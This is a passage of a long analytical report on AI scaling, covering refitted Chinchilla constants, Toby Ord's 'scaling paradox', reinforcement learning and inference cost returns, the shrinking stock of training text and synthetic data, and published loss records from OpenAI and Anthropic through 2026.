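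The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The exponent for compute rises to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. That figure falls to about 40 if a and b are both one standard error higher, and rises to about 60 if both are one standard error lower. The old constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants remove this inconsistency because they imply a ratio of about 20.

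The last row of the table shows what would happen if both exponents were 1/2. Hoffmann and colleagues take that value from theoretical results about simpler networks and training procedures, and they encourage researchers to look for methods that raise the real exponents.

| Source of the exponents | a | b | ab/(a + b) | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimate | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91× |
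| 2024 refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49× |
| Simpler theoretical cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16× |

Under the refit, the time needed to halve the reducible loss depends on which of the three readings of "sustained spending" applies. If better algorithms count as extra compute, and effective compute keeps growing 11-fold a year as it has lately, the loss halves about every 19 months. If spending stays constant while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates, each halving takes about two and a half years. If spending stays constant and only chips keep improving, it takes almost ten years.

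All this assumes that the formula still holds far beyond the scale of the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in their results, so fits to very small models gave different predictions from fits to larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one large set of training runs, it and the Chinchilla formula both accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss. But when they were used to predict the loss of models larger than those in the fit, the new formula's errors were about a third as large. A formula's close fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the loss of a model a thousand times larger.

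### A floor but no wall

E is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my neighbor's dog is called", a perfect predictor could know how common every dog's name is and still not know which one comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The 2020 law had no such term, so under it the loss would eventually approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend had to flatten at some point, though they saw no sign of this in their data.

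In the newer formula, more compute always lowers the loss. Each 49-fold increase halves the remaining reducible loss, however large the model already is, so the gains get steadily smaller. Under the refit, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16. The first 49-fold increase would remove 0.08 and the second would remove 0.04, at which point the training run would be about 2,400 times larger than Chinchilla's. Even the first increase would lower the total loss by only 4%, from 1.97 to 1.90.

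Researchers have several theories of why the exponents are so small. Sharma and Kaplan, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), start from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. Photographs of a head turning from left to right may have a million pixels each, but only the angle of the head changes from one to the next. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways, and a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N regions. Each region is then about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network draws a straight-line approximation inside each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), so a = 4/d.

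Under this theory, learning is slow because the data vary in many independent ways. The 2022 value of a implies that d, the number of these ways, is about 12 for text, but the 2020 law's exponent for model size, 0.076, implies about 53. Either number fits the theory unless someone measures d separately, which is hard to do for language.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), call the case above "resolution-limited", because the network needs more parameters or examples to capture finer detail. They also describe a "variance-limited" case, in which the training set is already very large for the model. The remaining gap to the best loss for a model of that size then shrinks in proportion to 1/D, whatever the data are like. This is much faster than in the resolution-limited case, but the loss only gets closer to the limit set by the model's size.

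If the structure of the data does fix the exponents, a better algorithm may reduce the compute needed for every level of loss without changing the factor by which compute must grow to halve the loss again. Steady algorithmic progress would still keep the loss falling, since it multiplies effective compute every year. Changing the exponents would require different data or a different way of learning, and no theory rules those out.

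### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks people have misread these laws as good news. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the famous graphs use logarithmic axes, which make enormous increases in compute look modest. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would normally consider a method that scaled this badly close to useless. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord says people in any other field would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

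He also argues that algorithmic progress hasn't solved the problem. If better methods divide the compute needed for every result by three, the compute needed still rises by the same factor from one result to the next.

The million-fold figure depends on a law that leaves out E, the irreducible loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.97, because more than 1.8 of it is irreducible. Ord says the Chinchilla results make scaling look even worse, since their graph of loss against compute bends away from a straight line. But an irreducible floor produces this kind of bend even if the reducible loss follows a perfect power law. Reducible loss is a fairer measure of progress, and halving it takes 49 to 91 times as much compute, which is still a very large increase but far less than a million-fold.

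A more important reply is that low loss is not an end in itself, and a small drop in the average can include a large improvement on the few tokens that matter. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and that a model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 1% to 50%. This improvement lowers its average loss by only ln(50)/1,000, or about 0.004, which would be barely visible on a graph.

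Putting the sizes and training tokens of Chinchilla and Gopher into the formula gives Chinchilla a loss that is lower by 0.03 with the refitted constants and by 0.06 with the original ones, a difference of 1% to 3%. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, which was more than seven points better than Gopher. A drop in loss can also bring little useful ability, because a model may lower its loss by learning more dogs' names. We therefore have to measure how much ability a given drop in loss brings.

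Ord accepts much of this reply. He says the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than its technical scores, and developers had good reason to be impressed in 2020 because there was so much room to increase spending. He calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He also notes that people learn without reading the whole internet, so a much more efficient method must be possible. The paradox therefore matters most to the claim of eventual superhuman AI if spending stops growing and researchers find no better methods. Otherwise it mainly explains why progress has been so expensive.

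### Reinforcement learning

Developers have measured the returns to reinforcement learning much less thoroughly than those to pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of work by GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding it for correct answers to math problems. At regular intervals during training, they had the model try each of 1,000 problems it had not trained on 16 times, and recorded the average success rate.

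The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. For the team's best method, s was about 2, which means that a run makes 90% of the possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. Further compute then adds almost nothing. Under a power law, each doubling of compute would instead remove the same share of the remaining error.

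Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly forecast the result at 100,000. But the ceiling applies only to one model trained in one way on one set of problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that looked worse in short runs had higher ceilings in long ones.

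So these curves don't show that reinforcement learning as a whole is about to level off. The formula also has a built-in ceiling, and a success rate can't rise above 100%, so a test that is too easy will always produce a plateau.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided that problem by using a measure with no upper limit. They trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and gave each agent an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often it outscored the others on the same levels. The rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points for each tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent would outscore one trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five. The team used its formulas to plan a run with 100 times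 the compute of its first tests, and that run set a new record on Craftax.

In Craftax, small networks beat larger ones over part of the range, contrary to the overall trend. Zheng and colleagues link this to interference between the skills an agent is learning, and argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment. Their agents learned from scratch in simple games, so the numbers can't be applied to language models.

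*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the shape of these curves in language models mathematically. In its account, a model already has a set of strategies, and reinforcement learning changes how often it uses each one. Over a limited range, both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can approximate this process, so a developer who sees a straight line may be seeing the lower part of an S-curve. When the team predicted later results from early training, their accuracy depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

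If reinforcement learning only selects among strategies a model already has, pretraining may limit what it can achieve. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing how often a model succeeded on its first attempt with how often it succeeded in any of 1,024 attempts. Training on math usually improved the first attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 1,024, perhaps because it had stopped using strategies that occasionally worked. But on a planning task called BoxNet, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. In a separate comparison across six tests, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have used those strategies.

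Training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same math problems moved their scores in opposite directions on many other tasks. The runs were fairly short and the models had 12 and 14 billion parameters, so larger systems may behave differently. Still, developers who want AI that can do "virtually all tasks" can't assume that rewarding correct math will improve everything else.

### Do the returns justify the cost?

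Ord's second argument is about how much compute these later stages need. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a difficult high school math contest, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later graph for o3 showed about the same slope.

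He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, which needed about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier work suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute would have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, six rather than three, so it would take about a million times more compute.

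Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap only because developers had started with so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total cost of training. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded in November 2025 that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. That would leave developers to scale up inference, which they must pay for every time someone uses the model.

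Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning often pays off through longer reasoning, but disputes how bad the returns are. The estimate of those returns relies on slopes drawn from a few points on a company's graphs, and better methods can change those slopes. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the company's spending. The objection is strong against the million-fold figure, which multiplies several rough estimates. There is better support for the more modest finding that reinforcement learning has used extra compute less efficiently than inference.

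Epoch AI also points out that the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly. In April 2025, a model called o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and the cost had fallen to about a third. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later. This trend may make small models look more capable than they are, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

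Ord's conclusion also depended on pretraining having stalled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has since started to fall much faster.

People also dispute whether AI has been improving only because developers let it use more compute on each task. Ord compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, and attributed 63% of the gain on a set of science questions and 92% of the gain on a math test to longer reasoning. Ord also thinks it plausible that the cost of the best AI agents is growing exponentially. AI would become less competitive with human labor as it improves if that cost grew faster than the agents' time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. If both tripled each year, AI would cost the same relative to human labor as before.

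Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why the cost of using AI might rise. A model may need more compute for the same task, or it may be doing a larger task that would also have cost more with human workers. Only the first brings AI closer to being too expensive to use. The essay illustrates this with invented data, but a follow-up on Redwood Research's blog applies the distinction to METR's records of models attempting software and research tasks.

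For each model, the follow-up takes successful attempts on tasks near the model's time horizon and divides the cost of the AI by the cost of a person doing the same work. The typical ratio for recent models is about 3%, and it has not risen as the tasks have become longer. Even when the analysis counts only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as human labor, the time horizon doubles about every three months, nearly as fast as with no cost limit.

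The follow-up also explains why Ord found higher costs. He divided the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. But that budget has to cover the longest tasks the model completes, which may be several times longer than the horizon. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on a one-to-two-hour task it completed, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length.

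This is good evidence against the idea that recent progress came mostly from unsustainable spending on each task. It is weaker evidence about what AI work costs in general, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them, and because the analysis estimated most costs from token counts and list prices. It is also consistent with Ord's finding that longer reasoning produced most of the gain when reasoning models first appeared, because a model can reason for much longer than its predecessor and still cost far less than a person.

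However, more inference can't replace better training indefinitely. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute do better at every inference budget. Using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute to match the same performance.

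METR found a similar pattern in July 2026, when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model that human volunteers had already heavily optimized. People needed roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The best agents achieved this for less at first, but their progress slowed, and people became the better investment once the budget passed about $3,000. Older agents such as GPT-5 made no real improvement at any budget, so spending more on them did not substitute for using a better model.

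High inference costs are a less serious problem for the conditional claim than for a company that needs customers. Superhuman AI could exist before it was cheap enough for most uses. High costs would make the claim false only if no budget could cover the last difficult tasks, and the present evidence doesn't suggest that.

### How low is low enough?

No scaling law includes a point at which superhuman ability begins. The irreducible loss, E, is not such a point, because a perfect predictor of text would have to predict things that the writers themselves had to find out. A scientist can run an experiment and write down the result, but a model that predicts the result from the description of the method has to infer what will happen. A system might surpass people at nearly everything long before its loss reached E, or come very close to E while still lacking some rare but essential skill.

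Even the distance to E is uncertain. The two estimates, 1.69 and 1.82, come from the same experiment and differ by about 0.12, which is most of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss under the refit. Loss values also depend on the text and how the developer divides it into tokens, so a loss of 1.9 may not mean the same thing for two companies' models.

The reinforcement learning curves have a narrower version of the same problem. Khatri and colleagues measured success on problems similar to those in training, leaving open how well the gains carry over to other work. Even a 100% score on a set of math problems would not establish that a model can do anything beyond that set.

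The experiments do establish that more compute keeps lowering the loss within the range researchers have tested, and researchers can estimate how much compute a given reduction requires. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the pretraining formula also assumes the model sees each token only once. Under the refit, each halving of the reducible loss requires about seven times as much text, which developers may not have.

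## Experiments and estimates on data: does text run out first?

Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of how much human text is available for training. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up the high-quality text by 2024. A 2024 revision moved the most likely date to 2028. These figures depend heavily on what counts as usable text.

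### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues calculated the amount of text on the web from three estimates. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and one token takes up about four bytes. Those figures give 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each one, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mainly because the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

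Much of this text is of little use for training, but developers can train on the good text more than once. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed that 10% to 40% of the text is good enough once duplicates are gone, and that repetition can multiply its value by up to five. They estimated the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

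Their 2022 estimate of high-quality text was only about 10 trillion. The estimate rose because researchers learned that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can learn from the same text several times. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on what developers know how to do with it.

In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 330 trillion in 2028. The full forecast also allows for slower growth in compute, and it gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used the whole stock of text. They would use it up sooner if they trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

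The same trend would put the largest training sets of 2026 at about 58 trillion tokens, but the disclosed ones are smaller. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 25-trillion-token collection for an open model from Nvidia. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from 33 trillion tokens, they would reach the whole stock of text in about two and a half years, so 2028 or 2029 is still a reasonable guess. But some companies keep these figures secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google did for Gemini Ultra, and they may be using much more text.

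*AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese news article published by TMTPost in July 2026, reports that AI companies have been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. A million books of 100,000 words each contain only about 0.13 trillion tokens, so the buyers presumably want quality more than quantity. Text is much scarcer in most languages than in English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content.

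The stock of text still leaves a lot of room for growth. It would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP with model size and text in balance, about a thousand times the compute estimated for GPT-4. Developers could then keep enlarging their models without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains leveled off.

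### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and on up to 900 billion tokens, to measure how useful repeated text is for training. Their largest model, trained for four epochs (passes through the text) on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

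The team fitted the results with the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. In the experiments, R*, which sets how quickly repeats lose their value, was about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text and sixteen are worth 10.5, but the total can never exceed 16 epochs of fresh text, however many times the text is repeated.

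The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because it implies that another epoch never does harm. In practice, a model eventually memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured this in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh one. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs. With 500 million different tokens, the paper's fitted formula gives the lowest loss for a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 epochs, and more compute beyond that point makes the model worse.

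Scarce text also lowers test scores. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model with 400 million parameters had only a twentieth of the recommended amount of human text. Trained on that text repeatedly, it averaged 43.6% on nine tests, compared with 48.4% for the same model trained on plenty of fresh text.

Chai and Xiong's result would be a serious obstacle if it applied to every training method, but they tested only one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the method that would give the lowest loss with only 200 million tokens of training data and unlimited compute. With the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization, to as much as 30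 times its usual value. After that, larger models always did better. Training several models separately and averaging their outputs helped more than training one very large model.

The standard method reached a lowest loss of 3.75. Stronger weight decay lowered this to an estimated 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size, and averaging an unlimited number of such models lowered it to an estimated 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure depends on extrapolating to these unlimited cases, but the best system actually built, an average of five models, matched the loss the standard method would reach with 3.75 times as much text. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens showed similar savings at each dataset size.

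The team also gave a model further training on math text. Eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens of that text and averaged together scored 40.6% on three math tests, slightly better than one version trained on all 73 billion.

DeepSeek's training set is about 20,000 times larger than the largest in the main experiments, so the savings may not carry over. The stock of 300 trillion tokens is about nine times DeepSeek's training set. If the savings do carry over, a fivefold saving would make the stock equivalent to about 47 times that set. Each halving of the reducible loss takes about seven times as much text, so this would be enough for about two more halvings. After that, developers would need another source of data or a method that learns more from each word.

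### Better text or better models?

Developers have also made progress by choosing better text. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that compared this progress with the progress from better model designs and training procedures. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for designing and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, was much larger, and its makers had trained a program to recognize the text most likely to improve a model.

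The researchers trained models with combinations of recipes and collections at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and chose the best balance of model size and amount of text for each. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare losses, because a lower loss might only mean that the text was easier to predict.

At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, or 1.51× a year. Replacing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.24× a year. The sum of a fixed effect for each text collection and one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better recipe mostly helped regardless of the collection. But replacing both together cut compute about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains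 would suggest.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data may account for most algorithmic progress. This matters for the conditional claim because most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, and selections from a fixed archive can improve only so much. If spending stayed constant, data stopped improving, chips improved by 1.5× a year, and recipes improved by 1.24× a year, effective compute would grow 1.86-fold a year. A millionfold gain would then take 22 years, compared with 9 if algorithmic progress continued at 3× a year.

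The two researchers warn that their models were very small. Even their largest compute budget was about a five-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful selection probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Many recipe improvements also keep very large training runs stable, which doesn't help a small run.

The best mixture of training text can change with model size too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers compared three mixtures. The one that worked best for models with 1.5 billion parameters was the one they predicted would be worst at 32 billion.

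The measurements are also rough. They depend on which recipe represents each year and how well the researchers tuned its settings. The benchmarks mostly test English prose. The experiment left out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate.

### Text written by AI

Training on AI-written text can cause what researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the original data and drift toward a bland average (The AI Downside, *Model Collapse*, 2026).

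Rare facts can disappear by chance alone when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and that each new model learns only from 10,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the disease. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it.

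The AI Downside also cites Pew, which found signs of AI writing on over a third of web pages that have appeared since ChatGPT came out. Developers therefore have to be more careful about what they collect. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered out web pages that looked automatically generated.

Collapse is most likely when synthetic text replaces human text instead of adding to it. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing the two, or making the training data more varied, reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues found that such a mixture can even help. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had it write new text, then trained a second model of the same size on the original and new text together. The second model did much better than the first, and its loss roughly matched the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. It learned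 no new facts about the world from the generated text. It probably improved by combining what the first model had learned from the original text with what it learned from that text itself, much as averaging the two models' outputs would.

Developers now use synthetic text at large scale. Most of the models in *K2-Horizon* trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. Their developers found it hard to keep so much text varied, so they combined topics and other features of the prompts to produce tens of billions of different requests. They left most of the answers unchecked, reasoning that a long solution with one mistake still contains thousands of useful tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 92% on the 2026 AIME, a difficult high school math contest, so a model can still do well when nearly half its training text is synthetic. But there is no matching model trained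 only on human text, so nobody can tell how much human text the synthetic text replaced.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has a more direct comparison in a narrower field, law. Adding synthetic legal text to the pretraining data of a smaller Nemotron model raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

### Other media and private text

If an image or a second of video counts as about 30 tokens, the web holds the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that this is not enough to prevent a shortage. Scientific instruments produce far more data, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from, say, millions of terabytes of DNA sequences. The evidence is better for computer code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python programs into the training text could double the effective number of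 tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using this text would postpone a shortage by about a year and a half. But training on it would violate its writers' privacy, and it is split among competing companies.

Companies could also pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They consider this uneconomical, though it would be less so for an industry in which Anthropic alone spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. Much of the new text would probably repeat what is already on the web.

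### Tasks with a clear test

A model can also learn from practice, without human text, if there is a way to check whether each attempt succeeded. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic data from attempts to solve geometry problems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more recent version. The developers used reinforcement learning to train separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the experts could do.

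If a model solves a certain kind of hard problem in 1% of its attempts, it will produce about 10 correct solutions in 1,000 attempts. For mathematics or code, a proof checker or program tests can pick out those 10, and the next model can learn from work far better than the first model usually produces.

Now suppose the task is to write a business plan, and the only judge is another AI, which accepts 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If 10 out of 1,000 plans are good, it will accept 9 good plans and about 50 bad ones, so about 15% of the new training data will be good, compared with 1% of the original plans. If the judge's mistakes were random, judging the accepted plans again would remove most of the remaining bad ones. But if the judge always accepts the same kind of bad plan, judging again won't remove those plans, and training will teach the model to write more of them.

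Most work has real consequences that could serve as a test, but they can take years to appear and depend on much besides the decision being tested. A company with a good plan may still fail because of a recession. Slow feedback matters less to a claim with no deadline, as long as the spending continues until the results come in.

Superhuman AI has to match people at virtually all tasks, so excelling at mathematics and code is not enough unless those skills carry over to other work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes generalization from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited, which fits the mixed results of training Qwen and Gemma models on math. If it stays limited, developers will have to create practice material for one occupation after another. *We run out of data in 2028-2031* asks how much it would cost to put as much training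 effort into every major job as math and coding now get, and how far that cost would fall as AI took over part of the work. Whether a constant budget is enough may depend on the answer.

The definition makes this somewhat easier, because AI has to surpass people only at some tasks. For the rest, demonstrations by human experts could in principle be enough. Forethought points out that developers already pay for these, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. These demonstrations can't show performance better than that of the best experts, which would be a problem for anyone trying to build AI that far surpasses people in every field.

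Forethought expects AI to overcome the data shortage by discovering a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that trained AlphaZero can train a network to master either game, so an efficient algorithm found inside a data center would probably work on other jobs too. AI would first have to become very good at AI research, and Forethought concedes that a lack of data could delay this, since there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try next. But success is easier to measure in AI research than in most professions. Kim and colleagues knew that their methods got more out of the same text because the loss fell, and a program can measure the loss after every experiment.

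## Records of frontier models: what the spending has bought so far

Frontier companies change many things at once, so their records can't isolate the effect of a single change as experiments on small models can. The companies also kept the losses of their largest models secret until late 2026, when OpenAI published its figures in November and Anthropic followed in December. Those figures, indices of test scores, and estimates of the longest tasks AI can do are the best evidence of what several years of fast-growing budgets have bought.

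### Two records of falling loss

Pachocki reported the losses of models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

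A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, and 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.1. At 0.69 the perplexity would be 2, so the model's average uncertainty about the next token would equal that of a coin toss. No theory explains why new abilities should appear at that point. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a good reason to treat the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 as an educated guess.

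Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

By November 2026 OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the slower rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and a little over two years to reach 0.68. For a claim with no deadline, the rate matters much less than whether the loss keeps falling. Neither rate can continue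 forever, because no model can predict every token of code with certainty, and at 0.156 a year the loss would reach zero in under five years.

The bend is surprising if the scaling laws are right. When effective compute grows at a steady rate, the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so it falls by less each year. If the yearly fall suddenly gets several times larger, either effective compute grew faster than before or something about the measurement changed.

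It is hard to calculate how much faster, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss for this sample of code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. If the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 also applies to code, this improvement is equivalent to 2.6 times as much compute if the irreducible loss is zero, 12 times as much if it is 0.5, and about 100 times as much if it is 0.65.

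Anthropic and OpenAI measured their models on different text, so their losses can't be compared directly. 机器之心 lists many of the values that Kaplan published. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, had 0.237 in November 2026, and Anthropic's strongest internal model had 0.225.

These values give an average fall of 0.018 a year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After that, the average is 0.024 a year if the series ends with Fable 5.2 and 0.031 if it ends with the internal model. The 0.031 figure is probably too high for a fair comparison, because the earlier dates are release dates and companies finish training a model some time before they release it. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of the model it released in November.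 Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

The loss may have begun falling faster in February 2026 partly because AI now helps with AI research. If AI tools let researchers find and test improvements sooner, the loss should fall faster even with the same staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at that company to such help. But Pachocki says an AI-driven "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If the avalanche is still to come, AI assistance may not be the main reason for the faster fall that began in February 2026.

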